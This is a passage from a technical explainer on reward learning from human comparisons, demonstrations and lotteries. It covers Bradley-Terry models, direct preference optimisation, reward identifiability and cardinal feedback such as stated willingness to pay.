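where the product runs over i from 1 to K and each sum runs over the items from i onwards. For two items this is the Bradley-Terry model. In the room, the person ranks the trajectories in the correct order A, B, C, D with probability 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.31. The first factor is also the probability that the person demonstrates A, because a demonstration is a choice of the best among all four.

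A common shortcut, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, is to split each ranking of K items into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to them. A ranking of four items gives six pairs but consists of only three successive choices, so the six pairs are not independent evidence. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, under the model, both the split and the full ranking formula converge on the correct reward in every direction that the data cover, but that the full formula has a smaller error when there is a lot of data.

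Ranking several items takes more mental effort than choosing between two. In language tasks, though, much of the work is reading the context, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite the argument that a larger set spreads this reading over more answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

For a language model, the prompt x plays the part of the state and the whole response y is a single action. Liu and colleagues describe the standard pipeline. Developers first train the model to imitate responses written by people. Raters then compare pairs of its responses, and a reward model learns from the answers. This reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

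E[r(x, y)] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, the model before this last stage. A larger η keeps the two closer.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / η) / Z(x),

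where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the four trajectories in the room were four responses to one prompt and π_ref chose among them uniformly, the best policy would choose A 64% of the time at η = 1 and 86% at η = 0.5. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = η log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + η log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss for a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋ becomes

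−log σ(η log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − η log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x))).

This is the comparison loss with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on this loss, without generating new responses during training. The gradient update raises the probability of y₊ and lowers that of y₋, again scaled by 1 − p. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this factor, the language model could degenerate. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard pipeline.

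DPO is equivalent to the two-stage method if the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which real networks cannot. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how DPO can fail without this condition. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. The average reward then falls below that of the untrained policy. This happens even with unlimited comparisons whose outcomes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, whereas the two-stage method would not reduce the average reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*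 (2025) also finds that the two methods give different results when their models are misspecified, and that they differ in statistical efficiency.

### What the learner assumes about the person

All of these methods assume that the person judges by summed reward. A person might instead go by how a clip ends, or by how far each action fell short of the best one available. If the assumption holds, a single number describes how good each trajectory is, so the person cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model also constrains the choice probabilities. If the person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must pick A over C 88% of the time, because the log-odds add. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these conditions, along with the condition that answers don't depend on who gives them, and notes that real data often violate them.

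Training produces a reward function even when none can reproduce the person's answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then converges to the Bradley-Terry model that fits the answers most closely on average over the pairs in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee et al. suggest particular caution with datasets in which someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

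The person must also be able to see what the reward depends on. The original robot tasks penalised large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because nobody can see those forces in a video. Similarly, if the camera missed the rug, A and B would look identical. The person would pick each half of the time, and the learned reward would not depend on the rug.

The person's errors must also have the form the model assumes. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a person comparing two options whose returns differ by 10 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 times, but someone who is occasionally distracted will do so far more often. The 10% correction allows for these extra errors. Bıyık and colleagues instead use the probit model, in which the noise in the person's judgement follows a normal distribution.

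Finally, the pairs must differ in what matters, and preferably in nothing else. If the robot moves slowly in every clip where it avoids the rug, the answers fit a preference for slowness just as well. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to this kind of confusion because each answer carries so little information.

### Recognising good behaviour without producing it

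A person can compare two attempts at a task without being able to perform it. Steering a one-legged robot through a backflip would be hard, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that robot arms with many joints are hard to operate by hand, and that habits can distort demonstrations even when the controls are easy. For example, people seem to want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Liu and colleagues similarly note that choosing the better of two written answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

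Someone who cannot steer a robot past the furniture can still say which of two attempts is better. But the policy must produce a good attempt during training before anyone can prefer it. A demonstrator who knows a good route can show it directly, which saves the policy this search. Comparisons are therefore most useful when good behaviour is hard for a person to demonstrate but the policy can reach it through small improvements that a person would notice.

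### Why the source of the pairs matters

Suppose every comparison is between A and D. Their features differ by (1, −1), so training from zero moves both weights by equal amounts and ends near (1.5, −1.5). These weights predict the answers as well as the true ones do, since both give A a lead of 3. But they also give B and C the same return, and more comparisons of A and D will never change that. The mathematical guarantees for comparisons likewise cover only the directions in which the compared pairs differ.

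This problem occurs in real training when all the comparisons come from an early policy. When Christiano and colleagues collected every answer at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Gathering comparisons throughout training prevents this because the person sees the odd behaviour and can reject it. Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree is meant to improve on this, but it made performance worse in some of their tasks.

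The same problem appears when a reward model meets requests unlike those in its training data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. The two models trained on datasets that emphasise safety ranked 74% and 75% correctly, even though they separated good and bad responses by wide margins. The model trained on SHP, the fourth dataset, reached 78% with narrower margins, because its training pairs varied in more of the ways that mattered for the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

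Language model developers often work from a fixed set of comparisons, so they cannot ask raters about each new behavior the policy learns. The KL penalty partly compensates for this by keeping the policy's responses close to the kinds that raters compared.

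## What unlimited data of each kind can identify

Comparisons of A and D alone cannot distinguish the true weights (2, −1) from (1.5, −1.5), but comparisons of all six pairs can. Other ambiguities remain no matter how much data of one kind the learner collects.

Skalse and colleagues rank kinds of evidence by the ambiguities they leave. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in the limit. For demonstrations this is a policy, and for comparisons it is the probability of each answer. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data, the learner finds the group that contains the true reward, but has no way to choose among its members. A source f is at least as informative as a source g if the groups of f are at least as fine, meaning that

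f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

An engineer can use the same condition to check whether the data is good enough for a given purpose. If g(R) is the set of best policies under R and the condition holds, every reward in the same group as the true reward has the same best policies, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged. Their reward R(s, a, s′) may also depend on s′, the state in which the step ends.

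### Changes to the reward that the data may not show

Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a room has only two states, floor and rug. Stepping onto the rug gives a reward of −1, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0 on the floor and 10 on the rug.

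| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor to floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor to rug | −1 | +9 | 8 |
| Rug to floor | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Rug to rug | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Crossing the rug still has a return of −1 under the new reward, although stepping onto it gives 8. Stepping off one step later gives −10, which is −9 after discounting, so the return is 8 − 9 = −1. If the robot steps onto the rug and stays there, it receives −1 at every later step, a discounted total of −9, so its return is also still −1.

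Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so after n steps the return has changed by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes as n grows. The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore shift by −Φ(s₀) and keep their order.

S′-redistribution changes how the reward of a step depends on where the step leads, but keeps the average:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every s and a.

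Suppose a robot with worn wheels drives along the edge of the rug and drifts onto it half the time. A reward of −1 for drifting on and 0 for staying off averages −0.5, and so does a reward of 0 for drifting on and −1 for staying off, even though it reverses the preference. If an action can never lead to some state, the reward for that transition can be anything without changing the average.

An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that keeps the same best actions in every state. It requires a function Ψ of the state such that

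E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under the new reward. Optimal actions attain it, and the other actions may fall short by any amount. Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number are all special cases. Changing the weights in the room with four trajectories from (2, −1) to (1, −2) is another, since A is still the best choice.

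### What each kind of data leaves open

The main results of Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows how the environment works and knows both the discount factor and β. For comparisons, they also assume that the person judges every possible pair repeatedly.

| Unlimited data | What stays unknown | What the data settles in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action (Theorem 3.2) | Any optimality-preserving transformation | The best policies |
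| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy (Theorem 3.3) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories (Theorem 3.9) | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of steps the agent can never reach | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (Theorem 3.8) | Rewards of impossible steps | The reward of every possible step |

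A Boltzmann-rational person chooses among actions according to the differences between their expected returns. Potential shaping lowers the expected return of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the differences stay the same. S′-redistribution doesn't change the expected returns.

Comparisons do reveal S′-redistribution, because the person sees where each step led and can compare a drive in which the robot drifted onto the rug with one in which the same actions kept it off. Potential shaping remains hidden if the potential is the same in every starting state, because it then shifts both returns equally. Similarly, comparing language model responses to the same prompt leaves an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt.

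Fragments give the most information because they can be as short as a single step, or even empty. If P is the probability that the person prefers a single step to an empty fragment, whose return is zero, then

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

In the two-state room with β = 1, the person prefers a step onto the rug to nothing 27% of the time under the original reward, but would prefer it more than 99.9% of the time under the shaped reward. The clips that people compare in practice reveal less about the reward. If both clips in a pair always have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes none of the answers.

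The results for demonstrations concern policies, but recorded trajectories show a policy only in the states the person visits. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually takes every action, and so visits every state they can reach. If the person makes no mistakes, they avoid much of the environment, and the demonstrations barely constrain the reward there. They rule out only rewards that would make leaving the demonstrated path worthwhile.

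Theorem 3.2 also assumes that the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Without this assumption, an action the person never takes could still be optimal, as every action is under the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues consider the assumption demanding but not very dangerous for training a policy. If the person always takes one of two equally good routes, the learner will wrongly conclude that the other is worse, but a robot that avoids that route will do just as well.

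### Why mistakes carry information

A person who makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes reveals more about the reward than a person who makes none. Under the Boltzmann formula, the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference in return, so

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) log(P(A) / P(B)).

With Boltzmann noise, both demonstrations and comparisons reveal how much better A is than B. The person in the room demonstrates A 64% of the time and B 24% of the time, and log(0.64 / 0.24) ≈ 0.98. In a comparison they choose A over B 73% of the time, and log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99. Without rounding, both equal 1, the true difference. A person who never erred would always demonstrate A and choose it over B, which would show that A is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues say that Boltzmann noise reveals cardinal information, while noiseless comparisons reveal only ordinal information.

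They also stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose the person always means to demonstrate A but is distracted 10% of the time, and then produces one of the four trajectories at random. A appears 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, however large or small the differences in reward between them. The robot therefore reaches the goal in 95% of demonstrations and crosses the rug in 5%. Maximum entropy IRL would match these two percentages by setting the weights to about (2.94, −2.94). It would find the same weights if the true ones were (1, −2), or any others that make A the best, because it infers the size of the differences from frequencies that contain no information about it.

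Even with the correct noise model, large reward differences are hard to measure directly. At β = 1 and a difference of 10, errors occur about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the learner would need about 220,000 answers to see ten errors.

If β is unknown, the data cannot determine the scale of the reward. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves a similar result for several raters with different reliabilities. In its model, the data cannot determine the sign either, because a reversed reward fits equally well if the learner also assumes that every reliable rater tends to pick the worse option. To determine the sign, the learner needs outside knowledge, such as that most raters mean well.

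*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers noise whose spread s differs between responses. Comparisons then cannot determine the joint scale of rewards and spreads, so the paper adds judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the noise is normally distributed, the frequency with which a response of reward r passes each threshold gives (r − τ₁)/s and (r − τ₂)/s. These two equations determine both r and s.

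### When the remaining ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. With unlimited data, noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons each rule out every other change to the reward that would affect the agent. An engineer who trains a policy in the same environment can therefore use any reward that fits the data. A wrong value of β is also harmless here because it only rescales the reward.

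Optimal demonstrations determine the best policies but usually not the order of the rest, which matters because training often stops short of the best policy. For example, the weights (2, −1) and (1, −2) both fit a person who always demonstrates A, but they differ on whether a robot that fails to learn A should cross the rug or stay put.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) objects that this framework gives only a yes-or-no answer. If the feasible set contains two rewards that lead to different policies, the data are classed as insufficient, even when the wrong policy would perform almost as well as the right one. The condition is also hard to check outside simple cases. The paper proposes choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, and using that loss to measure the ambiguity.

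In the earlier example of the room with the wall-to-wall rug, the robot must choose between B and C after one error-free demonstration of A. If each weight lies between −1 and 1, the robot could lose up to 1 by choosing B if only the rug matters, or by choosing C if only the goal matters. Tossing a coin halves the worst expected loss to 0.5. If the person then says they prefer B to C, the robot can choose B with a worst-case loss of zero, although many weights still fit. The measure thus shows how much the robot could lose because of the ambiguity and whether another question is worth asking.

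### Combining sources

Two sources are incomparable if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Theorem 4.1 shows that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. This is because, for each source, some change to the reward would leave its data the same but alter the other source's data, and therefore the combined data.

The expected return of each action in each state determines the reward up to S′-redistribution. The exact return of each whole trajectory rules out S′-redistribution among the steps the agent can reach, but leaves some potential shaping undetermined. A learner with both kinds of data would know the reward of every reachable step.

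Skalse and colleagues add that most data sources seem to have similar ambiguity in a fixed environment. For steps the agent can reach, the data in each row of the results table leave open everything that the data in the next row leave open. Unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories therefore provide any information about the reward that unlimited noisy demonstrations could. Any reason to also collect demonstrations in the same environment must come from outside these theorems.

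Skalse and colleagues name two limits of their results. Real datasets are finite and often small, and the learner's model of the person is rarely exactly right.

### Moving to another environment

Suppose the robot with worn wheels gets new ones and no longer drifts onto the rug. From demonstrations with the old wheels, the learner could infer only that driving along the edge has an average reward of −0.5. If x is the reward for staying off the rug and y the reward for drifting on, then (x + y)/2 = −0.5, which allows any value of x. With the new wheels, the reward for driving along the edge is x because the robot always stays off the rug, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations whether that is good or bad.

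Theorem 4.2 generalises this. If an action's outcome probabilities in some state differ between the two environments, then for any chosen value, some reward in the group gives the action that average reward in the new environment. This is possible because the averages in the old and new environments give two independent linear equations in the rewards for the possible outcomes, which always have a joint solution. The theorem applies to any data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including demonstrations under all three standard models. Skalse and Abate show that even with a tiny difference between the environments, two rewards from the same group can rank policies in opposite ways.

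These are worst cases, and they require very large rewards when the differences are small. If the new wheels only reduce the chance of drifting from 50% to 49%, x would have to be about 5,000 and y about −5,000 for driving along the edge to have an average reward of 100. If the learner limits rewards to between −10 and 10, the average stays between −0.69 and −0.31, near the true value of −0.49.

Unlike demonstrations, noisy comparisons determine x and y separately, up to potential shaping, so they avoid this problem for steps that were possible in the old environment, but not for steps that only become possible in the new one. Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies even when the outcome probabilities change, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

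A reward learned from demonstrations or from comparisons of whole trajectories can produce the wrong policy when the discount factor changes. Suppose the person discounts at 0.9 but the engineer trains the robot with γ = 0.7. In the two-state room, the shaped reward fits all the data from a person who starts on the floor. But with γ = 0.7, the best policy under that reward is to step onto the rug and stay there, which returns about 5.7. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations cannot guarantee the right policy under any other discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

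Less ambiguity remains if the reward depends only on the state and the action. S′-redistribution is then impossible because the reward doesn't depend on the outcome, but some potential shaping usually remains. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine such a reward up to a constant if the person maximises return plus an entropy bonus. In the two-state room, a second person with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.7 would mostly keep off the rug, which rules out the shaped reward. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) restate "sufficiently different" as the condition that if a change to the reward amounts to potential shaping in both environments, the potential must be constant in at least one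 of them.

Under similar assumptions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any outcome probabilities if the experts' environments differ enough. A reward learned from one expert still transfers to small changes in those probabilities. The severe result for tiny differences therefore depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of a step.

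In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. Their method first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the environment whose demonstrations would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so no number of demonstrations in those environments will reduce it.

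The experiments used simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly. In one test, with ten training environments that differed from each other to a similar degree, each method received 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 unseen environments. A reward learned in a single environment had a worst-case loss of 0.18, worse than the 0.15 from copying the expert's actions. Rewards learned across all ten environments had a loss of about 0.03, whether the learner chose the next environment or cycled through them in order. Choosing mattered more on a set of 100 random mazes, where a version of the choosing method without the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100.

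The learner in these tests often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal but left the rest of the maze open. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good. An expert who could reach a goal would have headed for it and revealed less about the other squares.

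## Choices between gambles and judgements of how much better

Suppose a person who never errs compares every pair of trajectories in the room. Their answers give the order A, B, C, D, from which the learner can infer that the person minds the rug and that the goal matters more than the rug. But the answers would be the same if the true weights were (4, −1) or (1.1, −1) instead of (2, −1).

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can be sure of its trajectory, because it will pick A. Now suppose the path round the rug leads through a gap where the robot has a 30% chance of getting stuck and never arriving. It has to choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Under the weights (2, −1), the gamble has an expected return of 1.4 and B has a return of 1, so the robot should try the gap. Under (4, −1), the gamble has an expected return of 2.8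 and B has a return of 3, so the robot should cross the rug. Knowing the order of the outcomes (ordinal information) is not enough to settle this choice, because it depends on how large one difference is relative to another (cardinal information).

A person can supply this information by choosing between lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. The learner offers B for certain against a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. At p = 0.9 the person takes the gamble, and at p = 0.1 they take B. At the indifference point in between, the two are equally good:

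p · w_goal = w_goal + w_rug, so −w_rug / w_goal = 1 − p.

For the true weights, the indifference point is 1/2, so the rug matters half as much as the goal. The weights (4, −1) would put it at 3/4 and (1.1, −1) at about 0.09. The learner can narrow down the ratio without finding the exact point. If the person picks B over the gamble at p = 0.4 but prefers the gamble at p = 0.6, the rug matters between 0.4 and 0.6 times as much as the goal.

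### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved when a person's choices between lotteries fit a single scale of numbers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the theorem for lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Write P ≽ Q if the person finds lottery P at least as good as lottery Q. The theorem needs four axioms:

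- Completeness: for any P and Q, either P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P, or both.
- Transitivity: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ S, then P ≽ S.
- Independence: P ≽ Q if and only if pP + (1 − p)S ≽ pQ + (1 − p)S, for every S and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if P ≽ Q ≽ S, then for some p the mixture pP + (1 − p)S is exactly as good as Q.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that P ≽ Q exactly when u(P) ≥ u(Q), and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes:

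u(Σ pᵢhᵢ) = Σ pᵢu(hᵢ).

The preferences determine u except for an added constant and a positive scale factor.

The proof builds u from indifference points. In the room, the best trajectory, A, gets a utility of 1 and the worst, D, gets 0. By continuity, the person is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and D, and B's utility is the chance of A in that gamble. Under the true weights, B's utility is 2/3 and C's, found the same way, is 1/3. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble between A and D. This turns the lottery into a single gamble whose chance of A is Σ pᵢu(hᵢ), and the person prefers the lottery with the larger chance of A. For example, a coin toss between A and C has a utility of ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = 2/3, the same as B. Adding 1 to each of the four returns and dividing by 3 gives the utilities 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

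Lotteries can also test the learner's assumptions about the reward. Bowling and colleagues show that A is better than B by as much as C is better than D exactly when the person is indifferent between a coin toss over A and D and a coin toss over B and C. In the room example, suppose the robot reaches the goal in A and B but not in C and D, and crosses the rug only in B and D. If the reward is a weighted sum of reaching the goal and crossing the rug, both differences equal the penalty for crossing the rug. Someone who forgives a dirty rug if the robot reaches the goal, but not if it fails, would prefer the toss between B and C, so no pair of weights can describe their preferences.

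The theorem assigns a utility to a whole history, while a reward function scores single steps. To derive step rewards from that utility, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which states that placing the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they come from a discounted sum of step rewards, where the discount may vary from step to step. Without the fifth axiom, the reward for a step may have to depend on everything that happened before it.

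### Noiseless orderings and lotteries with unlimited data

Skalse and colleagues extend their analysis to these kinds of data. Their Theorem 3.10 covers a person who compares fragments of trajectories without mistakes. The answers never reveal the scale of the reward or the rewards of impossible steps. In some environments they determine everything else, but in others they are consistent with any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Longer fragments can help because rewards add up along them. For example, if a person accepts two steps on the rug to reach the goal but not three, then, without discounting, the penalty for each step is between a third and a half of the reward for the goal.

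Theorem 3.11 shows that noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories cannot determine at least the scale of the reward, the rewards of unreachable steps, or potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states. More can remain undetermined. In the room, (2, −1) and (4, −1) produce the same order, although none of these changes turns one into the other.

Preferences between lotteries over trajectories leave exactly those three ambiguities (Theorem 3.12). Unlimited Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave the same ambiguities if β is unknown. Learning from noisy comparisons relies on an assumption about the exact form of the person's mistakes, while learning from lotteries relies on an assumption about how the person handles probabilities.

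Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless comparisons, unlike most data sources, may not provide enough information to find the best policy, even if the environment stays the same. This is because knowing only the order of preferences is not enough when actions have random outcomes.

### Demonstrations as choices between gambles

A person who steers the robot in the room with the gap faces the same choice as in the lottery question. If they send it towards a gap that works 70% of the time, then 0.7 · w_goal ≥ w_goal + w_rug, so the rug matters at least 30% as much as the goal. If they send it across the rug instead, the rug matters at most 30% as much. Noiseless comparisons of finished trajectories cannot establish either fact, so the earlier result that unlimited comparisons reveal at least as much as demonstrations need not hold for a person who makes no mistakes.

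Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse decisions of this kind. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one costs c, and failing to treat someone who is costs 1 − c. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability q of a heart attack is at least c, so each decision shows on which side of q the threshold lies. If the probabilities the doctor meets have a density of at least p_c near the threshold, then

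m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

observed decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the room, the person tries the gap when its chance of success is at least 1/2, so the threshold is the indifference point from before. If the gap's chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one room to the next, 74 demonstrations locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

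Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can, in general, infer a person's preferences from substantially fewer decisions, and that no number of decisions is enough if the right one is always obvious. Any doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, whatever the doctor's value of c, so c can be inferred only from decisions made under uncertainty.

The learner has to know the probabilities as the person saw them. If the person thought the gap worked 90% of the time, sending the robot towards it shows only that the rug matters at least 10% as much as the goal, and a learner that assumes 70% will set that minimum too high. Laidlaw and Russell take the probabilities as known, but they show that under additional conditions the learner can still recover c when a doctor ignores some of the evidence, even without knowing which evidence.

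### Why rankings of responses can select the wrong model

Language model developers choosing between two models are also choosing between two lotteries over answers, because they don't know which prompts users will send, and training that improves some answers makes others worse. In a DPO training run in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the 100 tracked validation examples was higher than at the start.

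Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the best available model from ordinal comparisons of responses. Suppose two models differ on two prompts. The first gives better medical advice, and the second writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the advice and the other about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them. The proof does not establish how often or how badly algorithms fail.

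Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, quantify the loss. They describe a language model as a set of strategies learned in pretraining, plus a rule that assigns a strategy to each query but cannot distinguish between some queries. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between three queries. A quick strategy scores 1, 1 and 0 on them, a careful one scores 0.9 on each, and a guessing one scores 0, 0 and 1. The careful strategy has the highest total but is not the best on any query. Standard RLHF in effect gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each query, so the quick strategy gets 4 points, the careful one 3 and the guessing one 2.

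For any pretrained model with S strategies and any algorithm, there is an objective for which unlimited error-free comparisons still produce a model worse than the best by a factor that grows at least as fast as √S. This holds when there are far more queries than strategies or distinctions the model can make. It is a worst case, but Zhao and colleagues argue that something similar happens with reasoning. For each of 50 questions, they paired a correct answer that went back over its own steps with a correct answer that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Checking helps on hard problems, but answers that include it lose comparisons when it turns out to have been unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues also cite a voting method that needs only about log² S judgements of magnitude to keep the loss within a constant factor.

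These results do not apply if raters make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, because we can then infer how much better one response is from how often raters choose it. Whitfill and Slocum raise the serious objection that real frequencies may not show this. Nearly every rater would prefer correct spelling to an obvious spelling mistake and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would treat these two improvements as equally large.

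Their other two objections are weaker. Most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so we can't measure how often people choose each option, but a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs. They also found that the amounts people would pay for improvements did not follow the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry formula, but that formula describes how answers to one pair vary and does not restrict how the sizes of improvements vary across pairs.

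### Ratings, response times and willingness to pay

The simplest way to get cardinal information is to ask raters whether a response is slightly or much better than another. A rater who calls A slightly better than B but much better than C has also implied that B is better than C. However, the learner doesn't know how large a difference in reward each label stands for. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns this from the data by fitting thresholds on the difference in reward, with each label covering the range between two neighbouring thresholds. On held-out data, about 85% of its predictions were within one level of the rater's label.

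People also show signs of how strong a preference is without being asked. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) uses two of these signs, response times and agreement between annotators. Both are noisy and depend on other things, such as how long a text takes to read, so the method uses them only to rank comparisons by strength, and only within groups where the signals are comparable.

Whitfill and Slocum chose money because the numbers on a rating scale have no fixed meaning: a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. They asked five labellers for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers estimated that this took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing. To train on an amount w, they replaced the DPO loss with a squared error:

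(η log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − η log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)) − w)².

With the choices alone, training can keep widening the gap between two responses. Here it aims for a gap of size w.

On held-out judgements, this method's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. Some advantage was expected because only this method trains on such amounts, but the result shows that the amounts are more than noise.

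A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 cases, training on judgements of how much better one response was than another favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, and DPO did so 83% of the time. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

The gains were less clear when Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. The new method produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for DPO. When they weighted each case by the amount the labeller would pay, it led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse than DPO on matters of style, by 55.6% to 66.7%, as one would expect if it concentrates on larger improvements. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it beat GPT-4's answers 5.9% of the time, against 3.8% for DPO. They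 reported no significance tests for these comparisons, and the results depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the new method led by 65% to 50% on preferred responses, and with a stronger one both scored 34%. The weighted results favoured the new method at all three settings, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

### What a stated price assumes

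The labellers never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and actual payments are usually not very different. They also propose dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so overstating every amount by the same factor would do no harm. But the ratios would be wrong if labellers exaggerated more for some improvements than for others, for instance to sound concerned about safety.

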